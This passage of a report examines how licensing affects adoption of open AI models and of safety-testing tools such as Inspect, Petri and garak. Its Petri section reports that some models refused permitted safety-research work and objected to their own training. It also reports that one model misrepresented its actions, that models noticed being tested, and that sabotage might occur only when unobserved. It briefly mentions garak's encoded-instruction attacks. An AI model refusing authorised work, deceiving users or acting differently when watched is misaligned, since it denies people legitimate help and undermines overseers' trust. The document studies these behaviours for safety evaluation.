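The GPL was easier for companies to accept in Linux than in GCC. They could sell closed programs that ran on Linux, and change Linux on their own servers without sharing their changes. Hardware makers that did have to share changes knew that their competitors had to do the same. The BSD versions of Unix were permissively licensed rivals, but luckily for Linux, a lawsuit over their code discouraged users from 1992 to 1994.

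Copyleft seems to reduce adoption most when companies want to build closed products from a project's code and have, or can afford to create, a good replacement. Apple had the motive and the money to support LLVM as a replacement for GCC. Few companies had enough reason to replace Linux, because they could make money from what ran on top of it. But GCC and Linux are unusually successful, and there is no similar record for copyleft projects that no company ever tried.

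### Which models people download

Most published models have very few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Of the 851,000 models, 2,875, or about a third of 1%, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The number of models under each licence is therefore a poor measure of what people use.

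Longpre and colleagues instead weighted the licences of the most popular models by downloads:

| Licence of downloaded model | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allows open use | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Includes a use policy | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| None documented | 29.5% | 31.2% |

The share for models with use policies fell by a third, and the share of models under RAIL licences fell similarly. Openly licensed models gained only one percentage point, so users did not simply move to them. Nearly a third of downloads in 2025 were of models with no documented licence, which a strict legal department would reject. Many people who download models evidently don't check the terms or don't mind them.

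Downloads are also a poor measure of corporate use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, point out that a company may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve millions of customers. An automated test may download the same small model every day. Neither study can separate companies from students and hobbyists. A company can also download a non-commercial model to try it and then decide not to use it in a product.

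### Comparing similar models under different terms

Popular models differ in so many ways that comparing all permissive models with all restricted ones would repeat the problem in the software studies. A better comparison uses models from one developer that are similar in size and quality. Alibaba released most of its Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0 but limited the versions with 3 billion parameters to non-commercial use. Mistral also released large models under both kinds of terms. The table uses download counts that Lambert and Brand collected in May 2026.

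| Models | Apache 2.0 | Non-commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (text) | 1.5 billion parameters: 175.0 million<br>7 billion: 133.8 million | 3 billion: 89.4 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL Instruct (text and images) | 7 billion: 64.6 million | 3 billion: 80.0 million |
| Mistral's large models | Mixtral 8x22B Instruct: 6.1 million | Mistral Large 2407: 5.0 million |

The non-commercial text model had fewer downloads than both its smaller and its larger sibling, as one would expect if the terms deterred people. But the non-commercial image model had more downloads than the larger Apache version, perhaps because it needs less computing power. Mistral's non-commercial model had nearly as many downloads as Mixtral, even though Mixtral came out three months earlier. If a ban on commercial use cut downloads by 90%, the drop would show in all three rows, but differences in size and age could easily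 hide a smaller effect.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that FLUX.1-dev, an image-generation model, had more models derived directly from it than any other model on Hugging Face. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, released it for non-commercial use and offered a faster but less capable version, FLUX.1-schnell, under Apache 2.0. People who adapt image models, many of them hobbyists, mostly chose the more capable version. A business that wanted to sell an adapted model might have chosen FLUX.1-schnell instead.

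Language-model developers have moved both towards and away from permissive licences. Mistral's early Apache models were the basis for 57% of new derived models in December 2023. Developers then turned to Meta's Llama, whose licence includes a use policy and attribution requirements, and Llama's share reached 44% in August 2024. By February 2026 it had fallen to 11%, while the mostly Apache-licensed Qwen had risen from 1% to 69% in about two years. Licences were not decisive, since developers left Mistral for Llama despite its more restrictive terms. Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's success partly to its range of sizes, and Llama 4 lost ground under terms similar to those of earlier versions. Still, Llama's conditions may have made developers more willing to leave once Qwen was good enough.

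Lambert and Brand also propose a measure that allows for size and age, since small models get far more downloads than large ones. They divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same number of days after release:

*RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)*

Here *D* is the number of downloads of model *m* by day *t*, and *C₁₀* is the tenth-highest number in its size class *b*. A score above 1 means that *D* exceeds *C₁₀*. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 20.2 after 30 days, while its predecessor GLM-4.7 stayed below 1 under the same MIT licence. Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, reached 9.6 after 90 days even though its licence adds a condition for very large products. DeepSeek V3.2, under plain MIT terms, stayed below 1. Models can therefore be widely adopted despite a mild licence condition, and an open licence doesn't guarantee adoption.

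### What happened when developers changed the terms

Some developers have loosened their terms between releases. DeepSeek released V3 under a restrictive licence and, a month later, released R1, which has the same size and basic design, under the MIT licence. By May 2026, R1 had 24.8 million downloads and V3 had 16.5 million. The licence probably explains little of the gap, because R1's ability to reason step by step received worldwide news coverage. An updated V3, released under MIT in March 2025, drew only 5.2 million downloads.

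Google dropped its own Gemma terms for Gemma 4, which *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* lists under Apache 2.0. Gemma 3 had become popular under the old terms. Its 1-billion-parameter version had 36.5 million downloads by May 2026, the third-highest total in Lambert and Brand's smallest size class. A company that had ruled out custom licences could now use Gemma 4, but a rise in downloads would also reflect improvements in the model.

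Other developers have become stricter, usually to get money from companies that sell access to their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 added a clause that requires a company selling access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months (Willison, 2026).

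Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud companies that resell models exceed it. Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements. Yet Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter when its weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Companies were apparently willing to negotiate for a desirable model. The matching prices also suggest that users lost some price competition, because a host that owes the developer a share of its revenue has less room to undercut the developer than a host of a freely licensed model does.

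MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went further with M2.7, which according to BestHub is free only for personal use, non-profit organisations and research. BestHub links such restrictions to cheap coding subscriptions from big Chinese cloud companies, which had been selling access to open models.

The effect of a restriction depends on which companies it covers. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affects only a handful of very large companies. Moonshot's clause affects companies that host models, but not a shop that runs K3 for its own customers. A ban on commercial use affects every business. A contributor-run project could similarly place its demands only on large companies that sell its work, though its licence would then not meet the Open Source Definition.

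### Why American companies chose Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had requested documents and held briefings with Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes adoption to "cost, customization, and near-frontier performance". This explanation is more credible because the chairmen oppose the use of Chinese models and had reason to stress less flattering motives.

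Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the companies told the committees:

| Company | What it uses | How it uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot model | The base for Composer 2, its own coding model |
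| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families | Uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation |

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, described Qwen as "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. In a letter to DoorDash quoted by Quartz (2026), the committee chairmen gave another reason for using open models, which was to avoid relying on a few companies that sell closed ones. A company can thus choose an open model to keep control over its own products.

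The committees did not list the licence among their reasons, but customisation depends on it. Qwen's terms allowed Airbnb to adapt the model, run it on servers in the United States and pay Alibaba nothing. A non-commercial licence would have ruled this out, at least without a separate deal. If the AGPL works on weights, it might have obliged Airbnb to offer its modified model to every guest who used the assistant. Companies probably rule out models with unsuitable terms first, then choose among the rest on price and performance.

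A comparison with American open models supports this. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4 both use the Apache 2.0 licence, so a company that prefers Qwen to either of them can't be seeking a more permissive licence. The committees' report found that the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the chairmen's view that American developers had not yet matched the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility.

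Anysphere's choice suggests that a mild condition does not necessarily deter a company. The K2 licences already required very large products to display the model's name, and Anysphere still built its main model on Moonshot's work. The public learned of this only when an outside developer identified the base model, so outsiders may find it hard to check whether companies comply with such a condition.

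The committees investigated only three companies, all chosen because they used Chinese models. The investigation does not cover companies that considered a model and rejected its licence. The committees also found that Chinese developers can keep prices low partly because of state funds and subsidised computing. A volunteer project could not match Qwen's budget, so adopting the same permissive licence would not be enough to attract Qwen's users.

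Companies that adopt a model on permissive terms may face stricter ones later. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Like other users of downloaded models, it can normally keep the version it has. A developer who tightens the next licence therefore has most power over companies that need the newest model or have built a system around the developer's model, and much less over those that can switch quickly.

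## What has wide adoption done for open-source safety tools?

Several open-source tools are now standard among people who check AI models for dangerous behaviour. Government testers and at least one leading AI company use them on models before release, and the tools have found real problems. But no public record shows that a result from these tools has changed a company's decision about a release.

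### Four grades of evidence

Popularity is weak evidence that a tool makes AI safer. The table ranks four grades of evidence from weakest to strongest and illustrates them with an imaginary testing tool, Plumbline. Each real tool appears at the highest grade it is known to have reached.

| Evidence | Example with Plumbline | Real tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Downloads, or stars (bookmarks) on GitHub | 10,000 people star the repository | Pythia |
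| 2. Use in assessing models | An AI company reports Plumbline scores in a system card, its public account of how it tested a model | LM Evaluation Harness |
| 3. A problem found | Plumbline catches a model lying about what it has done | Petri, garak, and Inspect through Petri |
| 4. A release changed | The company delays the model and retrains it until the lying stops | None documented |

The fourth grade is the hardest to observe. A company that fixes a flaw before launch has little reason to disclose it, and it usually runs many tests, so outsiders can't tell which one led to the fix. The empty row therefore doesn't prove that these tools have never changed a release.

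| Tool | Licence | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT | The UK AI Security Institute, with Meridian Labs |
| Petri | Open source | Meridian Labs, and before May 2026 Anthropic |
| LM Evaluation Harness | MIT | EleutherAI |
| Pythia | Apache 2.0 | EleutherAI |
| garak | Apache 2.0, originally the GPL | NVIDIA |

### What Inspect does and who uses it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect, a framework for building and running tests, in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the results. To move Plumbline's tests to Inspect, for example, the group would enter each conversation as a task and have a second model grade the replies. Inspect would save a detailed log that others could open and check.

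Inspect also tests agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. It can run an agent's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes or attacks can't damage the tester's computer.

OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) says AISI chose open source to build trust and encourage participation. The MIT licence lets testers keep their changes secret, which suits those who don't want to publish something such as a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon. It also gives AISI no right to see a company's results.

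UK AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, other governments have also adopted Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made tests. In a project description on the funding site Manifund, the library's maintainers list METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among its users.

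AI companies' use of Inspect is less well documented. In 2024 UK AISI said the first 50 or so contributors included "frontier labs", but did not name them. The clearest case is Anthropic, which built its Petri tool on Inspect, according to The Decoder.

### Why METR and Apollo gave up their own tools

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, used to run its tests on its own open-source tool, Vivaria. METR's *Vivaria* announced that METR was moving to Inspect, winding down work on new Vivaria features, and advising others to start new projects on Inspect. It did not explain the decision, but METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024), written before the move, describes how the two tools differed.

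| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| How people share results | Through one central server | By sending each other log files |
| Simple question-and-answer tests | Possible with extra work | Built in |
| Going back to an earlier step and rerunning the agent with changes | Yes | No |
| People rating and commenting on an agent's possible next actions | Yes | No |

Vivaria was better at some things METR needed for studying agents. METR was already considering turning Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect. It has since built an open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect, and one of its staff calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. METR could probably get most of what it wanted by adding to Inspect, without maintaining a whole framework itself.

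*Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo had run tens of thousands of test samples on its previous framework, but found it painful to convert its tests whenever a partner used different software. It also expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken Apollo months to build.

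In exchange, Apollo gave up control over design. Unlike Inspect, its own framework made heavy use of type safety, which catches errors by checking that each part of a program receives the right kind of data. Apollo also worried that Inspect's maintainers might not prioritise the features it needed, and that moving its old tests would take weeks.

The maintainers' behaviour during the trial eased these worries. They often answered complex questions within hours and added several features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo felt the maintainers took its objections to the design seriously and began discussing improvements to type safety with them.

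Apollo gained influence this way but no control rights, so it relied on the Inspect team being helpful and could not have outvoted it. If the relationship broke down, the MIT licence would let Apollo fork Inspect, but Apollo would again have to maintain its own framework and convert tests for its partners.

Individuals can also influence Inspect by offering finished code. One outside programmer reported on Manifund contributing 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related projects over seven months. Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds testing tools, then based one of its packages on some of this work.

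### How a shared tool sets standards

Max Langenkamp and Daniel Yue used interviews with 23 people to study how open-source machine-learning software shapes AI practice. In Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's summary, common tools standardise how people work, speed up experiments and create communities.

Standardisation around a tool can affect people who don't use it. TensorFlow originally made programmers define a whole calculation before running any of it, while PyTorch ran each step as they wrote it. Interviewees found PyTorch's way easier, and Google later redesigned TensorFlow to work similarly.

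Convenience can also influence which problems researchers choose. A PyTorch user can solve most technical difficulties with one web search. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell contrast this with Fast Downward, a tool for automated planning, which is an older branch of AI. Fast Downward is harder to install, and they had to use a specialist forum to solve most of the problems they looked up. They argue that well-supported tools have drawn researchers towards deep learning for reasons other than its scientific merit.

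If testing works the same way, the contents of Inspect Evals matter a good deal. A tester can run one of its ready-made tests in an afternoon but may need weeks to write a test for a danger it doesn't cover. Testers will tend to measure what is easy to measure, so the library's maintainers can influence which dangers get tested.

A small group now controls what goes into Inspect Evals. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that maintains the library, accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Anyone else can report a fault or list a test of their own in a public register. The policy probably protects quality, but it also means wide use of the library does not give its users much say over what it contains.

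Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also explain that funding such software helps large companies recruit, makes their other products more valuable and gives them indirect control over the field, for example through decisions about which chips a tool supports. Users can resist, however. Facebook tried and failed to change the licence terms of React, its popular tool for building websites.

The interviews covered people who build AI models, not people who test them for safety. Interviewees can describe how a tool changed their work, but they can't show what the field would have done without it. Apollo chose Inspect partly because it saw Inspect as the tool other testers would naturally converge on, which is at least consistent with the theory.

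### How AISI improved Anthropic's Petri

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. The tester writes a short description of a situation, such as an employee asking a model to hide a mistake. An "auditor" model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Finally, a "judge" model scores the transcript for deception and other bad behaviour.

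Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI built tests for Sonnet 4.5 with a version that Anthropic shared before Petri's public release.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a later AISI test of whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. AISI tested four models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For instance, it asked models to help make another model less inclined to protect itself from being replaced. In some scenarios, it asked the model under test to help change itself in this way.

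Petri's auditor often invented suspiciously convenient tools or behaved unlike a real user. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, so AISI's researchers studied how Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, communicates with the company's servers, and rebuilt its tools and instructions inside Petri. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell these simulations from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

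The researchers found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few conversations, but the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. For example, they objected to making other models less independent and to taking part in their own training. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to format some text for the AISI study because the research involved deception.

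The result on sabotage is less certain. Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so about twice as often. When asked directly, both could usually distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real work. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

They report no effect on the release of Opus 4.5. They found no sabotage, so their main result gave Anthropic no reason to delay it, and we can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have acted on a worse result.

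Petri's openness brought improvements back to Anthropic. Souly and colleagues distinguished between clues in the task itself, such as unusually high stakes, and clues caused by a poor simulation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adopted this distinction, added a program that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and revised the scenarios. Together, the program and the revised scenarios typically cut Claude models' mentions of being tested by 47%. Petri 3.0's Dish add-on runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software, much as AISI had tried to do.

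Greater realism made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. A model may therefore score better on the new version without being safer.

### What Petri found in other companies' models

For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic also compared models from several companies. It tested each one in 181 scenarios with two auditors, and three judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. This gave 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best results overall.

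Of the models Anthropic tested, xAI's Grok 4 most often deceived users by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting what it had done when questioned. This is a specific problem a developer could try to fix, so it meets the third grade of evidence. Anthropic does not report whether xAI did anything about it.

A competitor might reasonably distrust a test when Anthropic designed it and Anthropic's own model tied for first. Using judges from three companies reduces that concern, but Anthropic still chose the scenarios. In May 2026 it gave up formal control of Petri, handing development to Meridian Labs, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company and make its results more credible.

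The handover also brought Petri closer to Inspect. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect at AISI, founded Meridian Labs, and Anthropic now lists Inspect among Meridian's tools. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September, still lists AISI as the author. PyPI's *JJ Allaire*, his profile on the main download site for Python software, lists Inspect and two Petri add-ons. No AI company controls these tools, but much of the field's testing now depends on one small organisation and a government institute.

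### LM Evaluation Harness and Pythia

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which runs standard tests on language models, had 9,961 stars on GitHub in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models* says that hundreds of papers have used the harness, and that dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, have used it internally. The list of organisations is partly out of date, since it still includes Mosaic ML, which another company bought in 2023. The harness also ran the tests behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

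Company employees help write the harness, though EleutherAI's core team makes the final decisions. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists people at Mistral AI and a Korean securities firm among the contributors to the May 2026 version. Some may have joined these companies after writing their code.

The harness is by far the older of the two main testing frameworks, but its effect on safety is harder to judge than Inspect's. Wide adoption of a testing tool improves safety only if people use it to look for dangers, and most of the harness's popular tests measure knowledge and reasoning. These tests help researchers check companies' claims, but a developer can also use the scores to make its next model more capable or to advertise it.

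Pythia is a family of models that EleutherAI made for research. The models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI published 154 copies of each, saved at different points in its training. Researchers can compare these copies to find out, for example, when a model begins to memorise its training text. Companies may use what researchers learn without running Pythia, so downloads are an especially poor guide to its effect. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a decision about a commercial model depended on Pythia.

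### A safety tool that began under the GPL

Inspect, the LM Evaluation Harness and Pythia all have permissive licences. A fair test of contributor control would compare them with similar tools under copyleft or non-commercial terms, but no safety tool under such terms seems to have well-documented use. The nearest case is garak, which attacks a language model in many ways and reports which attacks work.

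Leon Derczynski, then a professor in Copenhagen, released garak in June 2023. Derczynski's *garak, an LLM vulnerability scanner* (2023) shows that the tool was licensed under version 3 of the GPL. The page also reports that in early tests with garak, many more attacks using unusual encodings to disguise instructions worked on ChatGPT than on an older, weaker OpenAI model. ChatGPT was probably more vulnerable because it was better at decoding them.

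Garak was briefly under a copyleft license, but a release that piwheels' *garak* dates to 20 December 2023 already used Apache 2.0. The project later moved to NVIDIA, which has included it in a commercial-style auditing product, NeMo Auditor. According to NVIDIA's *garak*, many other companies have also built successful products on it.

Garak has grown since the change. It had 736 stars in March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and about 10,000 stars and 99 contributors in 2026, according to Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* now lists more than 190 kinds of attack.

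The permissive licence may have contributed to this growth by letting companies put garak into closed products. But NVIDIA's engineers and reputation must have helped too, and demand for such tools rose greatly over the same period. Companies could also have used garak under the GPL to test their own models without publishing anything. Garak was under the GPL for only six months, when it was new, which is too short a time to show how it would have done if Derczynski had kept that licence.

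NVIDIA gained more control over garak than Apollo or METR gained over Inspect, because it hosts garak's code and backs the project. Other contributors can still fork it, but NVIDIA decides what goes into the version most people use. NVIDIA also sells the chips and software that many of the tested models run on, so contributors have some reason to want a more neutral owner, like the one Petri now has.

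## Does low adoption mean little effect on safety?

Supporters of permissive licences can argue that restrictive terms make a project less useful for safety:

1. How safe AI is depends mainly on the companies that develop the leading models and the companies that deploy them, meaning put them into products.
2. A project changes what these companies do mainly when they use its work.
3. Restrictive terms keep these companies from using it.
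4. Restrictive terms therefore reduce the project's effect on safety.

The conclusion would follow if all three premises were true, but each is only partly true. The argument also depends on the assumption that wide use does no harm.

### Does safety depend on a few leading companies?

The most capable models are closed, which is a good reason to accept the first premise. The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* predicts that "the main action" will stay with closed models while open ones lag by a year or two. It describes models running loose on the internet as less worrying than AI systems gaining power inside influential institutions. But the lag may be shorter, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts it at six to twelve months.

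Customers also spend most of their money on closed models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) analyses requests sent through OpenRouter, where closed models accounted for 51.6% of tokens but 84.7% of spending in the week of 13 April 2026. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, concludes that people use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for cheaper, high-volume ones. Most applications also depend on one developer's choices, since only 35.8% used two or more models in the latest month of the stock-returns paper's data.

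But spending is a poor measure of danger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. The median violation rate was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Those rates surely don't hold for everything on OpenRouter, because most requests have nothing to do with patient care, but if they did, open models would cause about three quarters of the violations with just under half of the tokens. A model's age matters too. One old closed model, a version of GPT-3.5, had a violation rate of 93.3%. Still, a safety tool that only small open-model developers adopted could do more good than you would expect from their market share.

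### How can a project influence companies that don't run it?

A company can learn from a project without using its code or models, most simply by reading about its methods. Using a published method is adoption in the broad sense, but a licence on code or weights does not cover it, so restrictive terms do little to limit this kind of adoption.

Any developer can filter its own training data, for example, without downloading the model on which researchers tested the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the careful selection of training data as a state-of-the-art way to make open-weight models resist harmful changes. In a 2025 experiment it cites, researchers removed text about biological hazards from the data before training a model. The model was then more than ten times as resistant to being taught the missing knowledge as models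 with safeguards added after training.

Companies have plenty of outside work to learn from. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* counted 90 company papers, which one reader thought looked tiny beside what everyone else had published. The reader guessed, without counting, that there could be more than 90 outside papers on unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) alone.

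However, safety researchers need models to work with. *Position* (2025), which argues that leading companies should be required to release small versions of their models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies built on Meta's Llama models. It reports that several of the resulting techniques were later applied to closed models. The researchers needed Llama for this work, even though the companies behind those closed models did not have to use it.

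A project can therefore manage without corporate adoption more easily than without researchers. A non-commercial licence may exclude more research than it appears to, though, because many researchers work at companies or with them. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 258 papers that needed access to model weights. About half had authors at companies, and about 35% had authors at both companies and academic institutions. A professor working with a company's engineers would have to ask whether a ban on commercial use applies to their joint experiment.

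People also carry skills from one employer to another, as BigScience's contributors did when they moved to AI companies. Someone who learned to design deception tests while working on Plumbline, the imaginary testing tool, could design new ones for an employer. Plumbline's licence would not prevent this, but the employer would decide whether to run the tests.

Public standards can spread separately from software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open release lets civil society, regulators and researchers help set best practices. The Plumbline group could publish rules for a sound deception test, and a company could follow them using its own software. But a standard needs wide adoption to work. Even Lemmer-Webber (2015), in *Why I Am Pro-GPL*, accepts that pushing adoption is sometimes important for standards. The group might therefore release the rules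 on permissive terms and the tool on stricter ones.

A government could also require companies to test models for deception before release, so that rejecting a tool's licence would not let them avoid testing. Lawmakers would probably specify what the test must measure rather than require a particular tool, since few would want to force companies to accept one group's private terms. A little-used tool could still give officials a working example to copy, though no AI safety tool under restrictive terms seems to have done so yet.

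Finally, a project can prove that a safety practice is possible. If a dozen volunteers can test a model for deception and publish every result, a company can't easily say that such testing is impractical, although it can reply that what works for a small model would not work for its largest one. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) similarly finds that a handful of non-corporate projects offer nearly complete transparency, but notes that these projects usually rent their computing power from large technology companies.

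All these routes mean that restriction reduces a project's effect on safety less than the second premise implies. But a permissive project can publish methods, train people and advise governments just as well, so the routes don't give restricted projects an advantage. A group that chooses restrictive terms must therefore expect some other benefit from them.

### When do restrictive terms keep companies away?

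The third premise is true of some terms and some companies. Google bans the AGPL, and non-commercial licences exclude businesses by design, but companies have accepted milder conditions for models they wanted. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, agrees that copyleft can leave a project with fewer users. It recommends weaker terms for some libraries (code that other programs build on) in the GNU Project's *How to Choose a License for Your Own Work*.

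| Kind of library | Recommended licence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a free data format that competes with a restricted one | Apache 2.0 | The format needs support from closed programs to succeed |
| Competes with an established closed or permissive library | LGPL (milder copyleft) | Under the GPL, developers would just use the competitor |
| Does something specialised and has no established competitor | GPL | Developers have no easy alternative |

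By this reasoning, the Plumbline group should use permissive terms for its results format, because the format is useful only if many testers can read it. It could use strict terms for a grading model that nobody else can match. It would also need to watch for competitors, because a library in the last row moves to the second as soon as a company publishes a good substitute.

Permissive terms don't guarantee adoption either. Ogg Vorbis is a free audio format created to compete with MP3. *Stallman on Ogg Vorbis using permissive licence* (coriordan, 2008) quotes Stallman as saying in 2001 that it was "wise" to let closed programs use some of the code, so that companies would help the format succeed. The GNU Project now admits that most makers of closed software ignored Vorbis anyway, and that the sacrifice "ultimately won us little". That may be too gloomy, since Spotify and many video games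 later used the format, but a good free alternative was not enough to make companies abandon MP3, which their customers already had.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the Plumbline group has to choose between a permissive licence and one that requires users to fix the problems the tool finds, like the viral safety licence that Vendrov and Kozak proposed. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that risk is spread evenly across AI use.

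Under the permissive licence, companies responsible for 60% of AI use adopt Plumbline. They ignore many of the results, so the risk from that use falls by only 5%. Under the restrictive licence, companies responsible for 6% of AI use adopt it, but the risk from that use falls by 20%.

- Permissive: 60% × 5% = a 3% cut in total risk
- Restricted: 6% × 20% = a 1.2% cut in total risk

The restricted tool would have to cut risk by 50% among its users to match the permissive one, since 6% × 50% = 3%. On these figures, the argument that low adoption means little effect on safety looks strong.

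But companies that reject the restricted tool may still test with another one. Suppose the companies responsible for the other 54% of AI use build their own equivalent and apply it to 80% of that use. Suppose also that it works as well as the permissive Plumbline, cutting risk by 5% wherever they apply it.

| If Plumbline is restricted | Share of AI use | Cut in risk there | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
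| Plumbline | 6% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Companies' own equivalents | 43.2% | 5% | 2.16% |
| Together | 49.2% | | 3.36% |

The restrictive licence now leads to the larger cut, 3.36% against 3%. The two cuts are equal when the equivalents cover two thirds of the 54%, because 1.2% + (54% × 5% × 2/3) = 3%.

A company that rejects a tool may still be tested another way, so the number of users doesn't show how much a restriction reduces testing. To find that out, the group has to compare what companies would do under each licence.

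The group's share of the credit depends on whether the companies would have built their equivalents without Plumbline. If they would have, total risk would have fallen by 2.16% anyway, so the permissive tool adds only 0.84 percentage points and the restricted one adds 1.2. If the companies built them only because Plumbline showed that such tests work, the restricted version deserves credit for the full 3.36%. The restricted licence is better by 0.36 points in both cases.

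The result also depends on the restricted tool being four times as effective among its users. If it cut risk among them by only 5%, like the permissive version, it could match the permissive total only if the equivalents covered all of the remaining 54%. In this example, restrictive terms can't reduce risk more than permissive ones unless they change how people use the tool.

Risk also isn't spread evenly across AI use. The 6% of use covered by the restricted tool probably carries less than 6% of the risk, because a company that agrees to fix every problem it finds was probably careful already. If that use instead carried 15% of all risk, Plumbline alone would cut risk by 3%.

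### Would companies build their own safety tools?

Large companies can afford to build their own alternative to a test whose licence they reject, as Apple showed with LLVM, and AI coding tools have made this cheaper. But a company that rejects the licence because it doesn't want to fix its model's problems has little reason to build a test that exposes them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* states that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for leading open-weight models.

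A company that does build an equivalent may keep it to itself. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees of leading AI companies who say some safety research goes unpublished, partly because of public relations concerns. It compares this with the self-driving car industry, where firms are reluctant to share crash data with competitors. The evidence from AI companies is anecdotal, and some of the secrecy has better reasons, such as the risk that a published test would help someone build a weapon.

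If every company keeps its tests private, each has to build its own, and smaller companies may go without. Outsiders also can't check whether a private test is any good. Covering 80% of the remaining use therefore seems optimistic for a test that could delay a profitable release. It is more believable for a tool that saves engineers time, which a company would want whatever it thought about safety.

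### Can adoption make AI more dangerous?

Work that makes AI safer can also make it more capable, and wide adoption spreads both effects. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies used it to make chatbots better behaved, but it also made them more useful and easier to sell.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, argued that it mattered little to companies' income at the time and that simpler methods worked nearly as well. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture quotes this as an example of a dangerous argument, that advancing capabilities does little harm if others would soon do similar work anyway. Conjecture replies that the harm is much greater than it looks and that a merely plausible argument does not justify the risk.

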